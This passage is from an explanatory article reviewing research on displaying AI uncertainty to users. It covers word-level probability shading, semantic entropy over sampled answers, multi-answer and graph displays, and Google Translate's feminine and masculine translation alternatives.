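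Accuracy did not change significantly in any group. In the word-level group, agreement with the AI rose from 82.7% to 88.6% when it was right and from 51.7% to 57.3% when it was wrong. Because half of the AI's answers were right and half were wrong, the effects of these increases on accuracy roughly cancelled out. (A table in the same paper gives somewhat different estimates, including an eleven-point rise on wrong answers.) If most of the AI's answers had been right, the same increase in agreement would have raised accuracy and made the display look useful, even if it hadn't helped anyone spot an error.

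The other displays reduced people's confidence in their own answers, by 0.23 standard deviations for the single percentage and 0.40 for the diagram. The diagram also discouraged outside checking. Participants who saw it clicked on a source link for 31.8% of questions, against 55.7% without any display (odds ratio 0.42), and searched the web for 24.7%, against 34.2% (odds ratio 0.81). The click figures are doubtful, because the rates reported separately for right and wrong answers, 11.8% and 20.4%, cannot average to 31.8%. But less checking would fit what participants reported. Those who saw the diagram said they based their final answer on the AI for 74.3% of questions, against 67.5% for those who saw no display. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the diagram as a substitute for checking elsewhere. Neither the single percentage nor the shaded words significantly reduced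 clicks or searches.

The researchers offer two reasons why accuracy didn't improve: the questions were hard, and models' uncertainty estimates are often overconfident. The second reason doesn't fit the whole-answer scores very well. The displayed uncertainty was 87%, 75%, 55% and 42% for the four wrong answers, and 52%, 21% and 7% for three of the right ones. A participant who rejected every answer above 50% would have been correct on five of these seven questions, or 71%, compared with the group's 61.7%. Seven answers are far too few to establish that the scores are reliable in general, but they suggest that the scores were useful and that participants made little use of them. One participant complained of not understanding how the system determined its certainty, and nobody had told the participants what a score of 55% should mean for a yes-or-no decision.

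### Why shading might raise agreement

One explanation is that the red fell on the wrong words. A word can have a low probability because the model lacked a fact or only because several wordings would have worked, and the formula colours both cases the same way. In the programming study, the highlights on "class" and "return" clearly marked harmless variation. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (2025) also found that token-level uncertainty does not always track correctness, particularly when the prompt supplies information for the model to use. In the medical answers, the decisive word usually comes early, as in "Fever is not a common symptom". The sentences that follow support that answer, and the model may assign their words high probability whether the answer is right or wrong. Some participants described the shading as "visual noise", although others found that it guided their attention.

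Misplaced colour can explain why accuracy stayed flat, but not by itself why agreement rose, since readers who ignore uninformative colours should behave like readers who see none. Something about the display must have reassured readers, most likely the unmarked words. If a tool marks doubtful words, a reader may conclude that it has checked the others and found them sound. Several programmers told Vasconcelos and colleagues that they read unmarked code as correct. In a paragraph with only a few red words, this inference would make readers more likely to accept the whole answer, whether it was right or wrong. That matches the pattern in the medical study, though the study did not test the idea directly. A cleaner test would shade the same number of words at random. If agreement still rose, the cause would be the presence of the colours, not the information in them.

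*HoT* (2025) tested a loosely related kind of highlighting, which links the model's reasoning to supporting facts in the question instead of marking doubt. The 63 students who judged the highlighted answers were right about 84% of the time when the model was correct, but only about 55% of the time when it was wrong. People also miss errors in plain text, so this gap does not prove that the highlights misled the students.

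The three displays are also hard to compare because they differed in more than their level of detail. The word scores came from token probabilities, while the other two displays used uncertainty scores that the model was asked to state as numbers, with an extra calibration step for the diagram. The displays also looked different, and the diagram reorganised the answer into arguments, which may have made it easier to follow. Villavicencio and colleagues defend using different scoring methods because each level calls for its own in practice, and they reviewed the scores to remove obvious conflicts between levels. Still, the experiment supports only the finding that this word-level display raised agreement compared with no display, and cannot establish that finer detail itself does so. The finding is useful to developers because shading words by their token probabilities is the easiest version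 to build wherever an API supplies logprobs.

### Colouring less, and colouring something else

Highlighting based on the same kind of probability worked much better in an experiment on car shopping. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) asked 120 people to use a search tool built on GPT-3 to decide which of two SUVs had more cargo space for its length. For one group, the tool coloured only the measurements with a token probability of 50% or less, in red. For a second group, it also coloured the other measurements green. A third group saw no colours. In the last of the three tasks, the model tended to get one vehicle's cargo space wrong, often by giving the figure with the rear seats up when the question was about the space with them down.

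On that task, 26% of participants without colours chose the right vehicle, compared with 53% in the red-only group and 58% in the red-and-green group. The colours worked by prompting people to ask again. Among participants who put the whole comparison into their first query, 15 of the 31 with colours asked a meaningful follow-up question, compared with 2 of the 19 without. The colours did not significantly change how reliable people found the tool.

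The task suited highlighting unusually well. A wrong number in a comparison of measurements changes the decision, and numbers have few synonyms that could split their probability. Readers could also ask a follow-up question about a doubtful number. This usually brought the right answer, more often than it normally would, because the researchers gave the model the correct measurements for everything except the first query of the last task. They had also chosen a case in which the model's errors had low probabilities. The experiment shows that readers can act on a good signal, which developers still have to find a way to produce. It offers little evidence of what readers would do about a confident error, which would have appeared in green.

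Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *U-Lens*, try to do this by training the score on checked claims. They took 7,059 words, sentences and passages from 150 answers by an open model, Qwen3-8B, and had GPT-5.4 search the web to judge whether each was supported. They then trained a simple statistical model to estimate the chance of support from signals Qwen3-8B produced while writing. The tool ranks pieces of text by one minus that estimate. Like the edit rule for code, this score is meant to estimate whether something needs correcting, which is what the reader wants to know. It can inherit GPT-5.4's mistakes, and it may need retraining for a different model or subject.

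Before building the tool, Mei and colleagues asked twelve regular users of language models to read three answers each, mark whatever they doubted and explain their thinking aloud. The participants marked single dates and terms, whole sentences and passages, and sometimes the relation between two statements. One asked why a text mentioned an observation in 1054 but later gave 1968 as the date of first detection. Each date could look certain on its own, so shading uncertain words would not reveal the conflict. The participants wanted to see the least certain parts first rather than every doubt at once, with an explanation on request, and they were content to leave minor doubts unresolved. They would usually search the web to check a specific date or name, but preferred to question the model further about a vague statement.

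The finished tool therefore lists doubtful passages in order of priority and gives a reason and a suggested action for each. Eighteen people used it to check material for an imaginary teammate, and could make only a limited number of checks. They worked more efficiently and reported a lower workload than with a simpler version that labelled the support for every sentence as low, medium or high. Both versions took their sentence scores from the same trained model, so the comparison avoids a weakness of the medical study. But the full tool added explanations, ranking and advice together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The experiment also didn't test plain text, so it doesn't establish that either version is better than text with no uncertainty information.

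## Showing several sampled answers

Software can distinguish uncertainty about a fact from a free choice of words by asking the model the same question several times and checking whether the answers mean the same thing. Shading words by their probabilities doesn't make this distinction. If ten answers name the same city in different phrasings, only the wording varies, but if they name four cities, the model probably has no stable answer. The software can turn how much the answers differ into a number for a program to test, or show the answers to a reader.

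### Ten answers, three meanings

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) presents a measure of this kind. It is meant to detect what the paper calls confabulations, which are wrong claims that change with irrelevant details such as the random draw. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib may sometimes name the protein KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D.

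The method first samples ten answers at temperature 1. It then puts two answers in the same group if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be true as well. The question counts as part of the context, so "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" belong together as answers to a question about France's capital. A second language model (GPT-3.5 in the main experiments) judges entailment. The software compares each new answer with one member of every existing group and opens a new group if none matches. Semantic entropy is the entropy of the groups:

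$$SE = -\sum_{c} P(c)\,\ln P(c)$$

Here *P(c)* is the combined probability of the answers in group *c*. When an API returns no token probabilities, a "discrete" version uses the share of the ten answers in group *c* instead. Farquhar and colleagues found that this version works about as well, so the measure can still be used with models that no longer return logprobs.

Suppose that six of the ten answers about sotorasib name G12C, three name G12D and one names G12V:

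| Meaning | Answers | Share | −Share × ln(share) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KRAS G12C | 6 | 0.6 | 0.306 |
| KRAS G12D | 3 | 0.3 | 0.361 |
| KRAS G12V | 1 | 0.1 | 0.230 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 0.898 |

The semantic entropy, calculated with natural logarithms, is about 0.90 nats, or 1.30 bits. It would be zero if all ten answers had the same meaning and 2.30 nats if each had a different meaning. If all ten were worded differently, comparing exact strings would also give 2.30 nats, even though six of the answers agree.

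Entropy depends only on the sizes of the groups, so it would still be 0.90 if the six answers were wrong. It is not the probability of an error. An even split between two meanings has an entropy of 0.69 nats, lower than the split in the table, although its leading answer has a smaller share (0.5 against 0.6). A program that accepts anything below 0.8 would therefore accept the even split and reject the one in the table. The share of the largest group may be more useful for deciding whether to print the leading answer. Ten answers also give only a rough estimate, since a rare meaning may not appear among them.

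### How well it finds errors

Farquhar and colleagues tested the measure on six open models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, all now old, using five sets of questions on subjects from trivia to biology. They checked whether the entropy of the ten answers predicted an error in a separate answer, sampled at a temperature of 0.1. Their score is the chance that a method ranks a random correct answer as more certain than a random wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, considerably better than the 0.691 for ordinary entropy, which counts differences in wording as uncertainty. Semantic entropy still ranks about one such pair in five the wrong way round.

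The grouping step also makes mistakes. When asked when BSkyB's digital television service launched, Llama 2 sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the software put the answers in separate groups and flagged a confabulation. Whether the difference matters depends on what the user wants to know, which a general rule about entailment can't determine.

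Longer texts need more preparation because regenerated sentences can differ in topic without disagreeing. One version of a sentence in a biography may describe the person's family and the next their profession. Farquhar and colleagues instead split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim could answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. The claim's uncertainty score was the average entropy across its questions. These scores separated true claims from false ones better than asking the model whether each claim was likely to be true.

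### Errors the model repeats

If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, the semantic entropy of those answers is zero. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address such errors, which can come from a misconception in the training data or a systematic fault in reasoning. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* nevertheless describes semantic entropy as "readily usable as a safety gate in clinical workflows". A model that has learned an outdated dose may state it every time, and a gate based on agreement between answers would accept it. High entropy can justify extra checks on an answer, but answers with low entropy still need their usual checks.

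How much this matters depends on how many errors repeat across samples. Farquhar and colleagues argue that confabulations, which vary between samples, made up a large part of their models' mistakes, because semantic entropy predicted errors better than a trained detector that could in principle catch other kinds too. But they had withheld the passages containing the answers, partly to induce confabulation. A newer model, or a product that looks up sources, may make a different mix of errors.

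Entropy can also be high when the answers are all correct. Park and Cho (2025), in *Efficient semantic uncertainty quantification in language models via diversity-steered sampling*, give the example of asking for one way to measure the Hubble constant, the rate at which the universe expands. One answer may use exploding stars and another the light of distant quasars. Both are correct, but they fall into different groups, which raises the entropy. A nonsensical third answer, about the colour of moonlight reflected from asteroids, would also form its own group.

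To separate the two cases, Park and Cho use a simplified version of an earlier test, in which the model answers again after its first answer is added to the prompt. Any influence of the first answer on the second counts as a sign of missing knowledge, on the assumption that correct answers would be independent of each other. This assumption seems doubtful for questions with many good answers, because a model that has just named one method may avoid repeating it because of the prompt's format, not because it lacks knowledge. Park and Cho present the test as an illustration and don't recommend it over others.

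### The cost of asking again

The published method generates eleven answers, ten to measure entropy and one to show the user. It also has to compare the ten, asking a judging model up to two questions about entailment for each comparison. This takes nine comparisons and 18 calls to the model if all ten mean the same thing, and 45 comparisons and up to 90 calls if they all differ. A system can generate the answers in parallel, so the user doesn't have to wait ten times as long, but the extra answers still cost money. The biographies contained about seven claims each, so even one question per claim would add 21 answers to check one short paragraph.

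Much of this effort is redundant, since most samples repeat a meaning that the software has already seen. Park and Cho reduce the waste by steering each new answer away from the previous ones. At every step, their program lowers the score of tokens that would make the unfinished answer resemble an earlier one:

$$\log \tilde q(y_t) = \log p(y_t) - \lambda \max_{s} E(y_{\le t}, s)$$

In this formula, *p* is the model's own probability for the next token, *E* measures how close the partial answer is in meaning to an earlier answer *s*, and λ sets the strength of the steering. The steering makes unusual answers too common, so the program afterwards weights each answer by the ratio of its original probability to its steered one. An answer that the steering made four times as likely counts for a quarter as much. Across four sets of questions, Park and Cho report covering more meanings with the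 same number of samples. The method runs a smaller model on the candidate tokens at each step. It also needs control over the choice of every token, so a developer who receives only finished text from an API can't use it.

### One answer or ten

A product could skip the calculation and show people the sampled answers. Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, tried this with nineteen people at Harvard, nearly all graduate students. They wanted to know whether seeing several answers would reduce people's misplaced trust and make them less inclined to treat the model as a person.

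Each participant worked on one of four prompts throughout: a question about who invented the lightbulb, a riddle about siblings, a comparison of Jupiter's density with Saturn's, or a request for advice on work-life balance. After giving their own answer, they saw three displays of answers from GPT-4: a single answer, ten answers, and another ten in which sentences with similar content had the same colour. Half the participants saw the single answer first and half saw it last. After each display, they filled in standard questionnaires on mental workload, trust in the system and how human it seemed.

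Neither the number of answers nor the colours had a significant effect on any of the three. With nineteen people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The participants also had at most four minutes to read ten uncoloured answers, and Swoopes and colleagues suspect that they may not have read closely enough to feel the extra work. Some follow-up tests produced low p-values, but these compared participants who had different questions, and the researchers warn that the results may be faulty.

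The interviews are more informative, though they can't show how common each reaction is. People took agreement as confirmation, and one participant said that after getting the same main answer repeatedly, "I wouldn't even check Google." Another concluded from the differing answers to the riddle that the model "has no idea what it's talking about". But a third took differing answers about the lightbulb as a sign of broad knowledge, and a fourth found the variety lifelike, since a human asked ten times would also vary. One participant who had asked for advice liked having ten answers because there was always something to approve of. Choosing the answer one likes is reasonable when picking a hobby, but with a factual question it would let readers pick the answer they already believed.

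Swoopes and colleagues ask what happens if the model generates the wrong answer more often than the right one. Their own riddle is such a case. Keira and Clarissa have brothers, Olive has a sister, Keira is the oldest child in her family, and the other two are the youngest in theirs. The answer is Clarissa, because only she can have an elder brother. Of the ten answers the paper reproduces, eight open by naming Keira and two by naming Clarissa, so a reader who trusts the majority gets it wrong. Grouping the answers by their opening claim gives a semantic entropy of 0.50 nats, so by that measure the riddle would look safer than the sotorasib example.

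Even the grouping is debatable here. Of the eight answers that open with Keira, two go on to reason that Clarissa has the elder brother, and a third concludes that nobody does. These answers contradict themselves, so they don't belong to any one group. A display that showed only the first line of each answer would hide the contradictions, which are the best evidence that something is wrong.

### Do inconsistent answers help?

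A larger experiment, *One vs. Many* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2024), found a measurable benefit. The researchers gave 252 people one, two or three passages that answered the question of which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Some passages named the United Kingdom, the correct answer, and others named Germany. The researchers edited each passage so that its supporting details fitted its answer and readers could not spot a false one by its style. In a pilot, about a fifth of people knew or guessed the answer.

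Participants then rated the AI's capacity and answered three comprehension questions, one about the main answer and two about supporting details. Inconsistent passages lowered their ratings of the AI's capacity and raised their comprehension scores. Both effects were stronger with two passages than with three. Lee and colleagues also considered how the results would change with the AI's accuracy. Two passages improved comprehension more as accuracy rose, while three passages reduced both comprehension and perceived capacity.

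A higher comprehension score suggests that people read more closely when the passages disagree. Closer reading may not help them tell which passage is true, and with only two conflicting passages they have no majority to go by. The experiment also used a single question. Still, it gives developers some reason to try showing two answers before trying ten, particularly when readers have the time and means to look up the point of disagreement.

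### From search trees to graphs

Reading more than two or three answers becomes tedious, so several researchers have tried diagrams instead. *generAItor* (Spinner, Kehlbeck and colleagues, 2024) displays the tree produced by beam search, a decoding method that repeatedly extends a small number of partial texts and keeps the most probable results. The user sees the branches with their probabilities and can choose another branch or edit the text. In one demonstration with GPT-2, changing only the name in a prompt from John to Jessica changed the predicted ambition from lawyer to nurse.

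Six non-experts and four computational linguists tried the tool. The non-experts found the alternative branches useful for ideas but complained of the manual effort. One linguist raised the more serious problem that when every token has a low probability, the tree misleads because it leaves out options nearly as likely as the ones it shows. Suppose it shows five branches at 3% each. A user could take them for the model's only options, but they account for just 15% of the probability, and a sixth option may have 2.9%. The linguist suggested letting users see perhaps the top 500 options on request. A display could also print the missing 85% as "other". Any short list of top alternatives can mislead in the same way, including the lists of up to twenty tokens that some APIs return.

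In *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) present GROVE, a tool that draws sampled answers as a single graph. They first interviewed thirteen researchers who work with language models, most of whom already judged a prompt by reading several outputs. One had asked her husband and a graduate student to run prompts by hand hundreds of times to find rare behaviour. Reading only one output also hides how similar a model's outputs are. A model repeatedly asked to invent a historic figure may name most of them "Elara", which nobody would notice from one biography.

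GROVE links the words of each output in a chain, then merges words from different outputs into one node if they are similar enough. It scores similarity with an embedding model, which represents text as lists of numbers so that related meanings lie close together, and subtracts 0.05 for each position by which the words' places in their texts differ. The default threshold for merging is 0.5. For very common words such as "the", the score comes from the neighbouring words. GROVE skips merges that would create a loop, and it joins each unbranched run of words into a single node. Nodes that more outputs share are larger.

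Merging shared words creates paths the model never generated. If one output reads "Elara was a British botanist" and another "Eleanor was a Scottish engineer", they share the words "was a", and a reader could trace a path from Elara to the Scottish engineer. GROVE therefore draws each output as its own continuous line through the graph and keeps the original texts in a list.

Three online studies compared the graph with a plain scrolling list. Participants acted as game designers and used each view in turn to examine descriptions of imaginary monsters and places.

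| Task | People in the analysis | More accurate view | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge which of two sets is more varied | 36 | Graph | 12 points |
| Answer questions about one set of 20 outputs | 26 | List | 5.7 points |
| Find differences between two sets of 20 outputs | 40 | List | 10 points |

All three differences are statistically significant. Participants were also about eleven seconds faster per question with the graph in the first task, but this difference fell just short of significance. The second study started with 44 people, but 18 did not complete both views, some because they ran out of time, so its result describes only the people who finished. About 80% of participants liked the idea of combining the graph and the list, but the studies did not test a combined view.

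The graph's one win depends on a questionable standard. Reif and colleagues counted the set generated at the higher temperature as the more varied one, even though the two temperatures differed by only 0.1. A higher temperature makes variety more likely but doesn't guarantee it. In their own example, a model asked for a Greek god answers Zeus at temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9. Some answers marked wrong may therefore have fairly described the texts on the screen, although this applies to both views and doesn't explain why the graph did better.

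The list's advantage matters more for someone checking facts, because it helped with questions about specific names, phrases and sources. Merging by similarity is also risky. Embeddings often place opposites such as "increase" and "decrease" close together, so a graph could merge the words on which two answers disagree. Requiring two-way entailment would keep them apart. The studies used only fiction, where such a merge does little harm. The graph also becomes unreadable when outputs are long or very different.

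Reif and colleagues also cite the Harvard experiment as showing that a single answer fosters undue trust, which goes beyond its results.

### Drafts in a chatbot

In 2023, Google's chatbot Bard gave users a "view other drafts" button that showed three responses to the same prompt, according to 9to5Google's *Google’s next Bard update brings ‘more variety’ to drafts* (2023). That April, Google changed the drafts to make them "more distinct from each other" and help "expand your creative explorations", according to the announcement quoted in Search Engine Land's *Google Bard adds more variety to drafts* (2023). In September, Google began occasionally showing users two drafts side by side and asking which one they preferred, Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Bard With Side By Side Drafts* reported. Users could decline to choose or opt out.

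Google presented the drafts as a source of ideas and later also as a way to collect feedback. They would have been a poor guide to uncertainty. With the probabilities in the sotorasib example, three independent answers would all agree for about 24% of users, who would see no sign of doubt. Making the drafts more distinct may cause the opposite problem, because they can then disagree even when the model would nearly always give the same answer. Park and Cho correct for this by reweighting their steered samples, but someone reading three drafts has no weights to apply.

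Google has since moved away from offering alternative answers in at least one product for developers, the simplified interface that LossFunctionary asked about. That is defensible if the alternatives are random draws with no explanation of how they differ, because the user has to work out the differences alone. Google Translate offers a narrower set of alternatives, feminine and masculine versions, so the user can see how they differ and choose between them.

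## Google Translate's feminine and masculine versions

The Turkish pronoun "o" can refer to a man or a woman, so "o bir doktor" means that somebody is a doctor without specifying their gender. English usually requires "he" or "she". Until December 2018, Google Translate returned only "he is a doctor", and for the same sentence about a nurse it chose "she". In both cases it added a gender that wasn't in the Turkish, without telling the user. The service had learned from hundreds of millions of translations on the web, and Kuczmarski (2018) acknowledged in *Reducing gender bias in Google Translate* that it had reproduced their biases. Prates, Avelar and Lamb tested similar sentences in twelve languages and found a strong tendency towards masculine forms, according to *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025).

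Google then began to show both "she is a doctor" and "he is a doctor". The first version covered Turkish phrases and sentences translated into English, and single English words such as "surgeon" translated into French, Italian, Portuguese or Spanish. Google added gender to its dictionary entries for single words, but needed a new system for sentences.

### Three requests and a final check

The sentence system first used a classifier to find Turkish queries with no stated gender. Johnson (2018), in *Providing Gender-Specific Translations in Google Translate*, estimated that about 10% of Turkish queries were ambiguous in this way. A list of pronouns would not find them all, because Turkish can leave the pronoun out. For example, "Biliyor mu?" has no pronoun and can mean "Does she know?" or "Does he know?" Google therefore trained a neural network on thousands of examples that people had labeled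 as gender-neutral or not.

If the classifier accepted a sentence, the system sent the translation model three requests: one for a feminine version, one for a masculine version, and one with no gender specified, which produced the default translation. A marker at the start of the input specified the gender. To train the model to use the markers, the engineers had sorted their training examples into translations with feminine words, with masculine words, and with neither. Johnson reports that the model produced the requested gender 99% of the time.

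In the last step, the system checked that the feminine version was feminine, the masculine version was masculine, and the two were otherwise identical. If a pair failed, the user saw only the default translation. In one of Johnson's examples, both versions had the right gender, but the system discarded the pair because one contained "really" where the other had "actually".

This caution limited recall, the share of eligible sentences for which users saw both versions, to about 60%. For the other 40% or so, users saw one version, with no sign that the system had chosen a gender. Given the 99% figure, gender errors can explain few of those failures. Johnson (2020) attributed them to differences in wording in a later post, *A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender Bias in Google Translate*. The model wrote the two versions independently and had learned them from different examples, so they often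 differed in ways unrelated to gender.

Google had some reason to require that the two versions differ only in gender, since a user might otherwise think that the choice between "really" and "actually" depended on the doctor's gender. But when the versions differed in other ways, the system fell back on the kind of biased translation that Google had built the feature to replace. A label saying that the Turkish sentence doesn't specify a gender would have avoided both problems, and the system needed only the classifier's result to add one.

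### Translating first and rewriting the result

In April 2020, Google replaced the Turkish system and extended the feature to Finnish, Hungarian and Persian sentences translated into English. The new system translates the sentence once and checks whether a gender-neutral phrase has become masculine or feminine. If so, a second model rewrites the translation in the other gender, turning "he is a doctor" into "she is a doctor". A final check confirms that nothing else has changed. Because the rewriter starts from a finished translation, it is much less likely to introduce a different adverb.

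The redesign also removed the need for a separate classifier for each source language, which had required a lot of labelled data. None of these four languages has gendered pronouns, so the translator may have supplied the gender of any "he" or "she" in the English output. Google added English-to-Spanish translation at the same time, using the older three-step approach.

Swapping the gender of English pronouns is difficult because the right replacement depends on the sentence. "Her" becomes "him" in "I saw her" but "his" in "I took her car". To create training data, the engineers took English sentences, generated every possible swap and used a language model to pick the most plausible one. They trained a small network on millions of these pairs of original and swapped sentences, both from masculine to feminine and from feminine to masculine.

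Johnson measured the results as "bias reduction". A translation counts as biased if it picks a gender that the source doesn't specify, and cutting the share of biased translations from 90% to 45% is a 50% reduction. For Turkish, the reduction rose from 60% with the old system to 95% with the new one. It was at least 90% for the other three languages. If the original service had picked a gender for all 100 eligible sentences in the example above, the new system would still silently pick one for about five. Precision averaged 97%, so about three in every hundred pairs should not have appeared. These are Google's own measurements, and they don't show how often users chose the right version.

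Because the second translation is a rewrite of the first, it will normally repeat any mistranslated word, so agreement between the two doesn't independently confirm the rest of the sentence. Some participants in the Harvard experiment took agreement between sampled answers as confirmation, and that inference would be even weaker here.

### What the user sees

According to Google's current help page, the message "Translations are gender-specific" appears above the two versions. They appear in alphabetical order by label, so in English "feminine" comes before "masculine". Languages without an alphabet use their standard indexing order. The order therefore doesn't depend on the model's probabilities. If the more probable version were on top, "he" would probably come first for doctors and "she" for nurses, and a user who copied only the top line would get the stereotyped version. Saving a translation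 saves both versions, so the user can later see that there were two.

The feature covers single words in several languages, and short phrases and sentences in fewer. Sometimes the service has only one version to offer, and it labels that version "Gender-specific translations are limited" to warn users that a translation in another gender may also be possible.

Without that label, patchy coverage can mislead. Users who are used to seeing pairs may assume that a single translation means the original stated a gender, much as some programmers took unhighlighted code to be correct. AlgorithmWatch's *Female historians and male nurses do not exist* gives an example from more than two years after the launch. "Developer" produced both a masculine and a feminine form in French, but "the developer" produced only the masculine. "The developer is a woman" also produced only the masculine, which is a mistranslation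 because the English sentence states the developer's gender.

### When a second version helps

The pair of translations is useful mainly because the reader may know the missing fact. Someone writing about their own doctor usually knows whether the doctor is a woman, but no model could determine that from "o bir doktor" alone. By contrast, if someone asked which protein sotorasib targets and got two rival answers, they would know the model was unsure but would still have to look up the right one.

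The choice is also easy to make because there are only two options, and they differ by a word or so, which the user can spot without comparing whole paragraphs. Google's final check discarded many pairs, but it keeps the differences this small. Bard's drafts were harder to compare because they could differ in content, structure and tone at once.

Some users won't know the person's gender either, such as someone translating a stranger's post about a doctor. They can't choose between the versions, but they learn from seeing both that the post didn't specify a gender and that they shouldn't repeat "he" as if it had.

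### Several people, and genders left out

Two versions are too few when a sentence mentions two people of unstated gender. *Generating Gender Alternatives in Machine Translation* (Garg, Gheini and colleagues, 2024), a study from Apple, uses the example "The secretary was angry with the boss." A system that assigns one gender to the whole sentence can offer a Spanish translation with two men or one with two women, but it leaves out the two mixed readings, either of which could be the true one. With *n* such people there are $2^n$ translations, so this sentence has four and a text with ten such people has 1,024.

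Garg and colleagues reply with a single translation that contains a choice wherever the gender matters:

| Part of the sentence | Masculine | Feminine | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | El secretario | La secretaria | secretary |
| "was angry" | estaba enojado | estaba enojada | secretary |
| "with the boss" | con el jefe | con la jefa | boss |

Three independent choices would allow eight combinations, half of them ungrammatical, such as "El secretario estaba enojada". The model therefore also has to link each choice to a person. Garg and colleagues train it to do so by adding a term to the quantity that training minimises:

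$$L = L_{\text{translation}} - \frac{\lambda}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log P_{m_i,a_i}$$

Here *k* is the number of places with a choice, and $P_{m_i,a_i}$ is the weight that one part of the model gives to the correct English word, such as "secretary", while it writes choice *i*. The constant λ sets how much this term counts. Once the links are in place, the user picks a gender for the secretary and another for the boss, and the software fills in the rest, so a sentence with ten people would require ten choices instead of 1,024 translations.

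This avoids showing every combination, but ten choices are still tedious, and the screen has to show something before the user makes them. If it shows the masculine forms, many users will leave them unchanged. In a long document, it might be better to ask only about the few people who appear most often.

The two versions also leave out anyone who is neither a man nor a woman. Kuczmarski wrote in 2018 that Google was already thinking about non-binary gender, but the current help page describes only feminine and masculine versions. Garg and colleagues also consider only these two. A third English version, "they are a doctor", would leave the gender open as the Turkish does, though some readers would take "they" as plural.

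In *Translate With Care*, Zahraei and Emami (2025) use "one" to avoid that problem. In their Finnish example, a king is Muslim, a queen is Christian, and someone is "helpful and kind", but the pronoun could refer to either of them. Translating it as "he" would attribute the kindness to the king, so they prefer "One is helpful and kind." That works after two people have been introduced, but "one is a doctor" is a poor translation of "o bir doktor". Zahraei and Emami accept that their solution can sound unnatural.

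### Programs that take one string

A web page can show two translations, but a program that fills in a form or sends an email often needs one. The response format in Google Cloud's *TranslateTextResponse* has a single text field for each translation, and the only second translation it can include is one that applies the customer's own glossary. When a developer asked in *How can I get both gender specific translations?* (2020) how to get both versions through the interface, the reply was that it didn't support them. The program therefore receives a translation in one gender, with no indication that the source didn't specify the gender, much like the contract system that had no way to record "unclear".

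The need for a single string justifies returning a default translation, but not hiding the ambiguity. The response could include the other version in an extra field, which existing programs could ignore. Some programs could also send the missing gender with the request. A hospital's software, for example, may have a record of each doctor's gender. Google's 2018 model already accepted a requested gender as input, so the technical obstacle seems small.

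### Language models and unstated gender

Large language models have not removed the bias. Zahraei and Emami tested a 2023 version of GPT-4 on translations into English from six languages without gendered pronouns, including Turkish and Persian. In contexts of leadership and professional success, GPT-4 and Google Translate used masculine pronouns four to six times as often as feminine ones. GPT-4 chose the right pronoun 89% of the time when the context contained a clue to gender, so it had difficulty mainly with sentences that lacked one.

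Newer models have a similar tendency. In *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*, Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez (2026) report that GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3.2 and other systems systematically favored masculine forms when translating 1,827 sentences about people's occupations from Basque, which has no grammatical gender, into Spanish and French. *ConGA* (2026) found the same imbalance in two models that translated from English.

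A masculine noun in Spanish doesn't always imply a man, so these results need careful interpretation. In a separate set of 363 Spanish sentences with gendered references, Murillo and colleagues found that 60% used the masculine in a generic sense. A model that uses the masculine this way may be following convention. That explanation is weaker for English, where "he is a doctor" normally describes a man.

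In *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*, Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use the information they have. They translated English sentences into Italian with three related models with seven billion parameters each, small and old by current standards. Some sentences used "they" for a single person, as in "The developer visited the hairdresser because they needed to cut their hair." Others came in pairs that differed only in "he" and "she", and a model passed only if it got both right.

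| Model | Masculine when gender is unstated | Pairs with both genders right |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 85.3% | 13.1% |
| TowerBase (further trained on translation data) | 85.6% | 12.3% |
| TowerInstruct (also tuned to follow instructions) | 75.2% | 36.7% |

The first column excludes outputs in which the software could not detect a gender. Instruction tuning improved results on both measures, but even the best model failed on most of the pairs.

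A translation model's own uncertainty may not reveal that a sentence is ambiguous about gender. Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias*, tested two older types of translation model, drawing 128 translations of each sentence. Models that handled clear sentences well did not necessarily become less certain when the gender was ambiguous. If every sample of "o bir doktor" comes out as "he", repeated sampling won't reveal the ambiguity. The system has to examine the source sentence, as Google's classifier did, or compare the source with the translation, as the redesign does.

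Asking a chatbot for every version was not a reliable substitute either, at least with early models. *Gender Bias in Machine Translation and The Era of Large Language Models* (2024) reports an experiment in which ChatGPT was given 50 sentences and explicitly asked for all the gender alternatives. It gave a complete and correct set for 16. For half the sentences, it omitted at least one valid alternative, and every omitted alternative contained a feminine form.

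Google Translate now uses Gemini for some translations. In *Get more context and understand translations more deeply with new AI-powered updates* (February 2026), Sheets announced a feature that offers alternative phrasings with tips on when to use each. The tips can make a difference clear even when the wording changes a lot. The announcement mentions tone, idiom and dialect but not gender, although PhoneArena's *This Google Translate upgrade could make languages way less awkward* described unreleased code with options for speaking to a man or a woman. Users can also supply a missing fact by tapping "ask" and describing their situation. But someone who can't read Turkish and has received only "he is a doctor" has no reason to suspect that the original didn't give the doctor's gender.

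## Hedges and confidence stated in words

A model can state its uncertainty in the answer itself, using words such as "I think", "probably" or "80% sure". A translation could read "he is a doctor (or she; the Turkish could mean either)". Such wording needs no second text field or special display, and it stays in the answer when someone copies it. A model can also write it even if its provider doesn't return logprobs.

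A model writes "probably" the way it writes every other word, and nothing in that process forces the hedge to match the model's probabilities. The model may write "I think" when its probability is split between two answers, or only because many polite answers in its training data begin that way, and the reader can't tell which from the wording alone.

### Calibrated statements and faithful hedges

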